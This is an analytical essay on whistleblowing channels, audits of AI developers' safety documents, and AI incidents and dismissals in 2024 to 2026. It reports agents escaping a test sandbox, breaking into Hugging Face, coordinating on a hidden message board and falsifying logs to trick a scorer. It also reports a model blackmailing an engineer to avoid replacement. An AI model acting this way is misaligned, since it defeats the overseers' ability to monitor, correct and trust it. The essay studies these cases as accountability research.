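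An organisation can absorb criticism by handling it correctly without addressing its cause. The interviews suggest how this could happen, although the researchers generally present the arrangements as improvements. The bank moved its channel from the compliance department to human resources so that it would feel less like policing and more like a concern for staff wellbeing. This may well encourage people to come forward, but it could also turn an objection to a product into a conversation about how the employee is feeling. At the NHS trust, the chief executive coordinated the answers to employees' questions and posted anonymised versions on the internal website. This showed staff that questions were answered, but it left the answers in the hands of the person who ran the trust.

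At least half of the concerns in all four organisations did not involve wrongdoing in the usual sense, and many managers would have dismissed them as grievances. Specialists can counteract this if they have enough independence, and they sometimes found a real risk in these concerns. In one type of case, compliance officers saw nothing relevant in a complaint and passed it to human resources, where a specialist noticed a compliance problem the employee had not mentioned.

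The bank and the NHS trust also paid for an outside legal advice centre. Its lawyers owed their duty to the employee, and legal privilege protected what the employee told them, whereas in Ruth's company privilege protected the employer. The bank learned only how many people had called and roughly what about, yet its staff thought the service made the whole arrangement more trustworthy.

These findings depend heavily on people who had reason to think well of their own channels. For example, compliance officers said that employees used to see them as police and now saw them as people who could help, but the researchers did not interview the employees. A person's role does seem to affect their opinion of whistleblowing. Van Portfliet and Phillips compared surveys from Britain, Ireland and Australia for a chapter in Kierans, Lewis and Vandekerckhove's *Selected Papers from the International Whistleblowing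 Research Network Conference at Maynooth University* (2021), and found that employers tended to be more optimistic about whistleblowing than employees were. They also noted that researchers have paid much less attention to how organisations respond than to the people who speak up.

The interviewees' complaints about their own superiors are more persuasive, since they had less to gain from making them. One government official had worked under three inspectors. Two confronted problems directly, but the third kept telling his staff to wait, even though he had the authority to act. Some of the organisations relied less on individual courage because they had rules for when a manager must pass on a concern, and to whom. Staff said these rules let them act when local managers wanted to wait or deal with a problem themselves. A rule like this could have required Ruth's manager to send her whole memo,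 including the recommendation, to someone outside his department, though that person would still have worked for the company that wanted to launch.

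## Audits of the safety documents that AI developers publish

Outsiders can rarely read an AI developer's internal records, so most research on AI safety reporting starts from the documents that developers publish. Researchers compare a document with a list of what it should contain, with the developer's earlier documents or with a rival's. These comparisons reveal gaps but not the motives behind them. For example, an auditor could see that Ruth's company gave no miss rate for its monitor, but not why it was missing.

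### Scoring what companies disclose

The broadest audit covers foundation models, large AI models that can serve many different products. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models after release. They asked companies to report on their own practices, and collected the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

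The fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because the scoring and the set of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, reports that the 2025 index added indicators and made several others harder to meet. It also covered four companies for the first time, two of which came last or nearly last. Some companies did withdraw information, however. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025.

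The index is therefore more reliable for comparing companies in one year than for following a trend. Even within a single year, scores partly reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the latest, and it also advised caution about the fall from 58 to 40 points.

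Much of the index has little to do with safety. In the parts that cover it, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published some tests of their models' risks but often left out the detail an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being any safer.

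For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

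All nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for "existential safety", which includes their plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. Anthropic got a B+ for the first and a D+ for the second. This gap could arise because companies gain credit more easily from documents than from safety work, or because controlling very advanced AI is harder than writing about it. The grades also depend on the judgement of a panel convened by an institute whose chair, Max Tegmark, says that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff".

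For what companies reveal once a model is in use, the main source is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to follow 13 organisations. It rated the progress of the leading companies and of the rest separately. The leaders had made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and violations of their rules. On incidents, the rest had made limited progress. (For usage information, the summary rates the rest as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.)

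These are broad ratings of progress, so a company can do well by improving from a very low level. The more useful finding is that companies choose to tell the public more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but not how common harms and serious incidents are. Usage figures can also serve as advertising, which is rarely true of incident figures.

### Scoring what companies promise

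An auditor can assess how tightly the promises in a frontier safety framework bind the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to an unrealistic standard.

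None of the 12 frameworks scored 25% or more for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most companies said only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Seven frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The scores measure whether a company has written down a promise, not whether the promise is good or the company keeps it. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the standard they used. However, they published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to any score it thinks is wrong.

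A score also goes out of date when the company rewrites its framework. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version Zhu could find of 12 developers' frameworks and measured how many of the changes each company had announced. Zhu matched each commitment in an older version to its counterpart in the newer one, then checked whether it now bound the company differently, for example by covering fewer models or replacing "will" with "may". For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

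Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to every twelve. Its changelog listed this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which showed that the timing had changed but not that reviews would be less frequent. Zhu counted this as a partial announcement. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving governments and outside researchers access to its models for testing, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. Its 12-item changelog mentioned neither the dropped commitment nor the remaining clause.

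The counts for each revision that Zhu traced were:

| Framework revision | Changes to commitments | Clearly announced | Partly announced | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
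| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | No account |

Excluding xAI, the companies did not clearly announce 64% of the changes and did not mention 30% at all. Meta also replaced the file for version 1.1 with one that covered fewer models, without changing the version number.

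Across all the revisions, including xAI's, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu argues that this fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, since an organisation that displays a formal policy will say more about what it adds than about what it loosens.

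The detailed figures suggest something slightly different. Companies left out 33% of the weakened commitments and 30% of the strengthened ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But they were more often vague about the weakened commitments (37%) than the strengthened ones (22%). This vagueness is closer to what the communications team did to Ruth's miss rate.

Zhu explicitly does not infer intent, since the people who write a changelog may think of a revision as a few themes and not notice each commitment that changed. The coding also has weaknesses. Zhu wrote the rules and settled every dispute, and no second person coded the documents. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, helped with the first round and carried out all the independent checks. A review of the disputed cases cut the share of changes that companies never mentioned from 53% to 30%, so that figure depends heavily on judgement.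 The share that they did not clearly announce fell only from 67% to 64%.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

The largest revision in the table is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the earlier version, Anthropic promised to pause training if the model needed stronger security than the company had in place, and to keep it paused until that security was ready. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

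Anthropic announced this change and said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It set out separately what it thought the whole industry would have to do. It reasoned that if one company pauses while its rivals carry on, that company loses its position and a rival builds the dangerous model anyway.

The experts who graded companies for the July safety index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

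The disagreement is partly about whether a company should leave a promise in its policy once it doubts that it would carry it out. Leaving it there would be a clear case of decoupling, and Anthropic deserves some credit for avoiding that. But a promise to pause is most useful when the company has a lot to lose by pausing, and the old wording gave staff and journalists a definite commitment to quote. Under the new wording, Anthropic judges for itself whether it is still in the lead. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if each company measures its risks against its competitors, they could all lower their standards together.

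Anthropic was also less open about the details than about the main change. In an account of more than 14,000 words, it clearly announced only 28 of the 86 changes that Zhu found. It did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also announced a new schedule for risk reports without saying that this replaced a rule requiring a fresh assessment whenever a model became notably more capable. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons showing every change to the text for five other revisions, but not for this one.

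Anthropic handled the pause commitment more openly in 2026 than in 2024. The first version of its policy committed it to pause or delay whenever its models became too capable for its safety procedures. The second version, in 2024, replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

### Gaps in the reports on models

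Reports on individual models can mislead by omission even when every figure in them is correct, most simply by leaving out a test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers rarely report results for the most advanced models on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as fairness and privacy. The gap can be wider for less prominent models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Almost all had a model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter, but a quarter of the 500 had no safety section. Many of the others had general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no explanation of how anyone had tested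 this or what had gone wrong.

Publishing more tests helps only if the tests measure safety. The 2024 *Safetywashing* paper, by Ren and colleagues, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that many of the benchmarks mostly tracked ability, so a more capable model would look safer. Developers now also test for dangerous abilities such as hacking. More capable models tend to get more worrying scores on these tests, so their ability no longer makes them look safer, but readers need to know which score is too high.

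Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon, the model it announced in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents on his Substack, thezvi, approved of the length but complained that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant. For example, Google said that Argon's results in red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, had "satisfied required launch thresholds". This statement doesn't include the scores Argon needed to pass.

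Mowshowitz also objected that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. He thought sycophancy was the clearest case. As an invented example, suppose a new model fails 6% of each of two safety tests, while Pro fails 9% of the first and 4% of the second, and Flash fails 4% of the first and 9% of the second. A company that compares the new model with Pro on the first test and with Flash on the second can truthfully report two improvements, even though one of the older models did better on each test.

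Most of these documents concern models that the public can use, but developers also use models themselves, sometimes long before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models. A model with bad aims could use this position to put flaws into the company's code or corrupt the training of its successor, even if the company never released the model.

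They want developers to disclose the capabilities of these models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. They ask how long the models work without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. Ruth's 40 trials would help answer the last question.

The public statements that Charnock and colleagues cite are much less specific. OpenAI said its research team had used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug a training run for new Codex models. Anthropic said its Mythos model was "widely used internally" late in its development. Neither statement gives the share of this work that a person checked.

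Companies have reasons to be brief. A detailed account could show competitors how they train their models, and admitting to little human oversight would attract bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish general summaries and give the details in confidence to regulators or trusted outsiders. But a general summary can mislead in the same way as the two sentences in Ruth's system card, so the arrangement works only if someone who has seen the details can say publicly whether the summary is fair.

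### A headline and the figure beneath it

Anthropic's documents for two models it released in June 2026 show how a reassuring claim can appear alongside a worrying result. Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which was not, share an underlying model. In its announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping them to misuse it, and that this level was similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. It referred readers to the system card for the full assessment.

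*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, summarises a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's researchers highlighted a test in the card by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test it. The card also showed that the model had become worse at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, and at handling the risk of self-harm.

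The claim and the sevenfold rise can both be accurate. Suppose an overall assessment averages 20 kinds of bad behaviour, each of which used to occur in 1% of tests. If one rises to 7% and the others stay the same, the average rises from 1% to 1.3%. "Low, and similar" is a fair description of that average, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the model with safety research. The ratio can also mislead, and Simula's summary gives no underlying rates. A sevenfold rise could be from 0.1% to 0.7%, which few people would worry about, or from 10% to 70%.

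A reader of the card could notice the mismatch, as Simula did, but could not repeat the test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but when a prompt triggered its safeguards, the system refused to answer or passed the prompt to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding tool, evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered.

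Simula called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. The criticism of the emphasis is fair, but Anthropic did publish the figure, which an outside body had produced. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It also judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and whether they had seen test material in training. Its review covers only a few cards and gives no scores, so it can't show how common the problem is.

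Simula also criticised Anthropic for a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user. In its summary, Simula called the safeguard "covert", which is only partly right. Anthropic said in its *System Card* for the two models that it had limited Claude's help with building advanced AI models and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anyone who read the card would know that the safeguard existed, but users would not know when their requests had triggered it.

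Anthropic was more direct in a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It said in the summary that it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### Whether criticism punishes openness

The main objection to auditing safety documents is that it can discourage companies from publishing them. If critics concentrate on the flaws in published reports, the most open companies get the most bad publicity, and all companies learn to publish less. Simula, for example, would have had nothing to criticise at a company that published no system card. Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing includes the same risk. If this objection is right, a poor system card is better than none, and critics should be hardest on the companies that don't publish one.

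The objection doesn't apply to audits that use a fixed list and give no marks for items left blank. In the July safety index, all three companies with failing grades were among the four that had not answered the survey. News coverage reflected the grades, and NDTV reported that xAI had fallen to seventh place and Mistral had come last. Mistral replied that the index didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. That may be true of some questions, but open developers can document their work well. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release open models, averaged 81 on the transparency index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

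The objection is much stronger against audits that start from what a company has written. Zhu could not calculate the share of changes that xAI failed to announce clearly, because xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Microsoft therefore appears to be the worst performer, with 86% of its changes not clearly announced. If xAI's 88 changes counted as unannounced, its rate would be 100% and the overall rate would rise from 64% to 71%. Similarly, reviewers can accuse a company of retreating from a pledge to pause only if it once made one.

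It is harder to tell whether criticism has made companies publish less. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score on the transparency index fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, these two ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. The objection predicts such falls, but the index doesn't show that criticism caused any of them. The test also became harder in 2025, though Anthropic faced the same test and lost only five points. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Google's 217-page report and Anthropic's higher risk estimate are evidence that heavily criticised companies can still become more open, though two examples don't establish a pattern.

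Whether a poor card is better than none depends on what it contains. The card for Mythos 5 included a figure that its critics could use against it, so readers were better off having it. The two sentences from Ruth's company contain no such figure, and they might stop a reader from asking about the monitor. Reviewers can reduce the unfairness by checking every major developer for the same item, including those that have published nothing. A review that criticised Anthropic for playing down the sevenfold rise could also list rivals that had not reported whether their models interfere with safety research.

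## Incidents and dismissals at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

When an AI system breaks into somebody else's computers, the victim has records too, so outsiders can check the developer's account against the victim's, which they can rarely do with a system card. Dismissals offer a similar check because dismissed employees may decide to talk. Several AI companies had such incidents or dismissals between 2024 and 2026, and these cases come closest to letting outsiders make the kind of comparison possible between Ruth's memo and the two sentences her company published.

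### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the order of events. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that the agents were its own, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

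OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack one day after discovering it, but five days after the victim had made the attack public. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI (2026) titled its first post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who read only the headline would have learned that the two companies were cooperating, but not that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was franker in the text, where it said its models were responsible and called the incident unprecedented. It also credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, and encouraged other companies' security staff to apply for access to its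 models.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such warning signs. As with Ruth's memo, one group had the information while another made the decisions, without anyone needing to hide anything.

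*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter about the breach.

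If that is right, the warnings are the closest real counterpart to Ruth's memo, and OpenAI's reply left out the most damaging part. But the allegation passed from employees to a newspaper to a political letter, and a company answering a list of questions may leave out what it wasn't asked about. OpenAI had by then acknowledged that it needed better monitoring, though this did not address whether staff had pointed out the problem and executives had gone ahead anyway.

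### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research studies AI safety. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's.

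METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also corrected OpenAI's first post, which had said the models broke in to get the answers to the test. They told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's post of 26 August also said that most agents already had the answers, though it still called looking up solutions a primary driver.

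These agents were trying to defeat the system that checked their work, partly by tampering with the records of their own actions, which goes beyond the ordinary cheating of looking up answers. METR and Redwood Research found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it small in scale.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven specific questions and mostly to the period from 7 to 13 July. This excluded May and June, when the behaviour first appeared, and the week after 13 July, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, objected that the investigators had not been allowed to ask whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the model that was mainly responsible,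 which OpenAI had closed even to its own researchers.

The investigators also had so little time that they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read many of the transcripts, although one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the model's account of a transcript did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators caught this error, but they could not have reread all the transcripts themselves.

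OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers stated that they had marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. One LessWrong commenter still accused the company of enjoying the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate. METR thanked the company and called the arrangement "an excellent precedent".

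The investigation laid the groundwork for the first great national panic over AI safety, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, so its effects were certainly not those of a publicity stunt. OpenAI earned credit for opening its records of that week to people who then made the company look worse, but not for May and June, where readers still depend on OpenAI's own version.

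Forlini noted that OpenAI's technical report contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's post-mortem and omitted the instructions OpenAI's researchers had written for the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far OpenAI had invited the behaviour.

### Anthropic's bad news

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure may have had a useful effect, either by prompting Anthropic to look harder at its own records or by making silence seem riskier.

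An earlier Anthropic disclosure was more clearly voluntary. In May 2025, the company's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test at a fictional firm. The model read emails showing that the firm was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In one version, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reported that models from several other developers also used blackmail in a similar test.

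Outsiders would not have known about the first test if Anthropic had left it out, so by Bayes' rule the admission should count for more than OpenAI's in July. That credit should be limited, because the scenario was invented and the result produced alarming headlines but no victim who could sue. The admission also suited Anthropic, which presents itself as the developer that takes such dangers most seriously. But Anthropic did publish the failure rate and the scenario, the same kinds of detail that Ruth's company removed.

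The cases so far differ in who made the information public:

| What happened | Who made it public first | When the company published its account |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | May 2025, with the model |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI staff see an agent reach the internet, late May 2026 | OpenAI | 26 August 2026 |
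| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July 2026 |
| Two employees warn OpenAI's executives, months before July 2026 | The press | Not in its reply to Congress of 31 August |

The companies were fairly quick to describe what their models had done. Of the five cases, only the one about employees' warnings to their bosses reached the public through the press. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but theory would predict that companies would omit such warnings, because outsiders had no way of knowing they existed.

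### What the breach cost OpenAI

OpenAI still faced scrutiny from Congress after disclosing the incident. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked for a briefing, including on why nobody had spotted the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later, Representative Greg Casar led 28 members of Congress in demanding more information (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). They complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs.

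OpenAI's reply at the end of August pointed Casar to a presentation it had given at Black Hat, a security conference. Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because it still did not include the logs. This is a small example of a company offering an earlier disclosure in place of requested records, and of the requester refusing to accept it. In a statement the same day, Casar's office also found Anthropic's answer insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

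Senator Richard Blumenthal also demanded records and objected to OpenAI's reported steps to limit independent accountability, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*. Common Dreams reported that Casar and 18 other Democrats asked for public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

The breach also led OpenAI to lock away the model mainly responsible and delay its most advanced training runs. According to the lawmakers who wrote to Altman, the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October. They wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place.

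Most of this damage came from the breach itself, and OpenAI would have faced some of it however it had announced the breach. The damage is still evidence against the idea that bad news reliably becomes good publicity. OpenAI's wording could at most have limited the damage, and the experiments on stealing thunder don't support a stronger claim.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and predicted that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities. This presents one company's failure as a general problem, but there is evidence that the problem is general. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the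 worst, or at least review the investigation. A systematic log would prevent companies from deciding afterwards which incidents were worth recording.

OpenAI has also published evidence of repairs. In late October, Constantin reported, the company announced that it had replayed the records of the breach through its new monitors, and that they raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach happened. This is better than a promise to strengthen safeguards. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the breach to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the new monitors should catch that incident. A harder test would use new misbehaviour that an outsider had designed and the engineers had never seen.

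### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI had a dispute two years before the breach over whether departing employees could criticise the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that, by mid-May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. The exit agreements of the time put that equity at risk.

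Such agreements make it hard to tell why people who leave stay silent. If eight people leave and only two complain, the other six may be content or may be protecting their savings. A company that benefits from such agreements cannot fairly cite the lack of complaints as evidence that its safety work is sound.

In July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that they had filed a complaint with it about OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure terms, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Senators also asked about reports that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of a new model despite employees' concerns. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

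In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, five senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict anti-retaliation rules and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI had these itself. The company published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024.

The sequence of events suggests that former employees, journalists and senators did the most to bring about OpenAI's policy on speaking up. The company published it only after people had spoken up to their own detriment, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had wanted to hear from them.

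OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. In 2025 they had co-written a paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes in which it works through a problem. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation and had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Balesni was trying to persuade developers not to adopt designs that would hide the chain of thought. Wang had signed a public call for slower AI development.

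In The Wall Street Journal's account, OpenAI opened an inquiry after a leak to the news site The Information, which reported on 1 September that the company's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff asked the three, among others, to attend meetings and unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

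OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

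The three call the reasons pretexts. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. According to The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about his proposal, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

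Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

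Some facts favour OpenAI. It had tolerated much public criticism from these people. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. A company looking for the source of a leak also has a legitimate reason to worry about disappearing messages to an outside researcher, though Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

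Other points favour the researchers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought OpenAI's stated reasons were weak and found it suspicious that they differed for three people fired at the same time. OpenAI had also chosen Korbak to deal with METR, and the researchers wrote that the company was making up its procedures as the investigation went along, which would have made them hard to follow.

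A third possibility, given the leak inquiry, is that OpenAI sincerely suspected the three of leaking, failed to prove it, and dismissed them for lesser things it found while investigating. In that case, OpenAI would not have fired them for raising concerns, but they would still have had jobs if they had kept away from outside safety researchers. Balesni seems to have considered something similar, writing that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

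The effect on their colleagues could be the same in every case. Korbak told the Journal that people still at OpenAI had said they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that staff would now be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of whether AI company staff know about and trust their internal channels.

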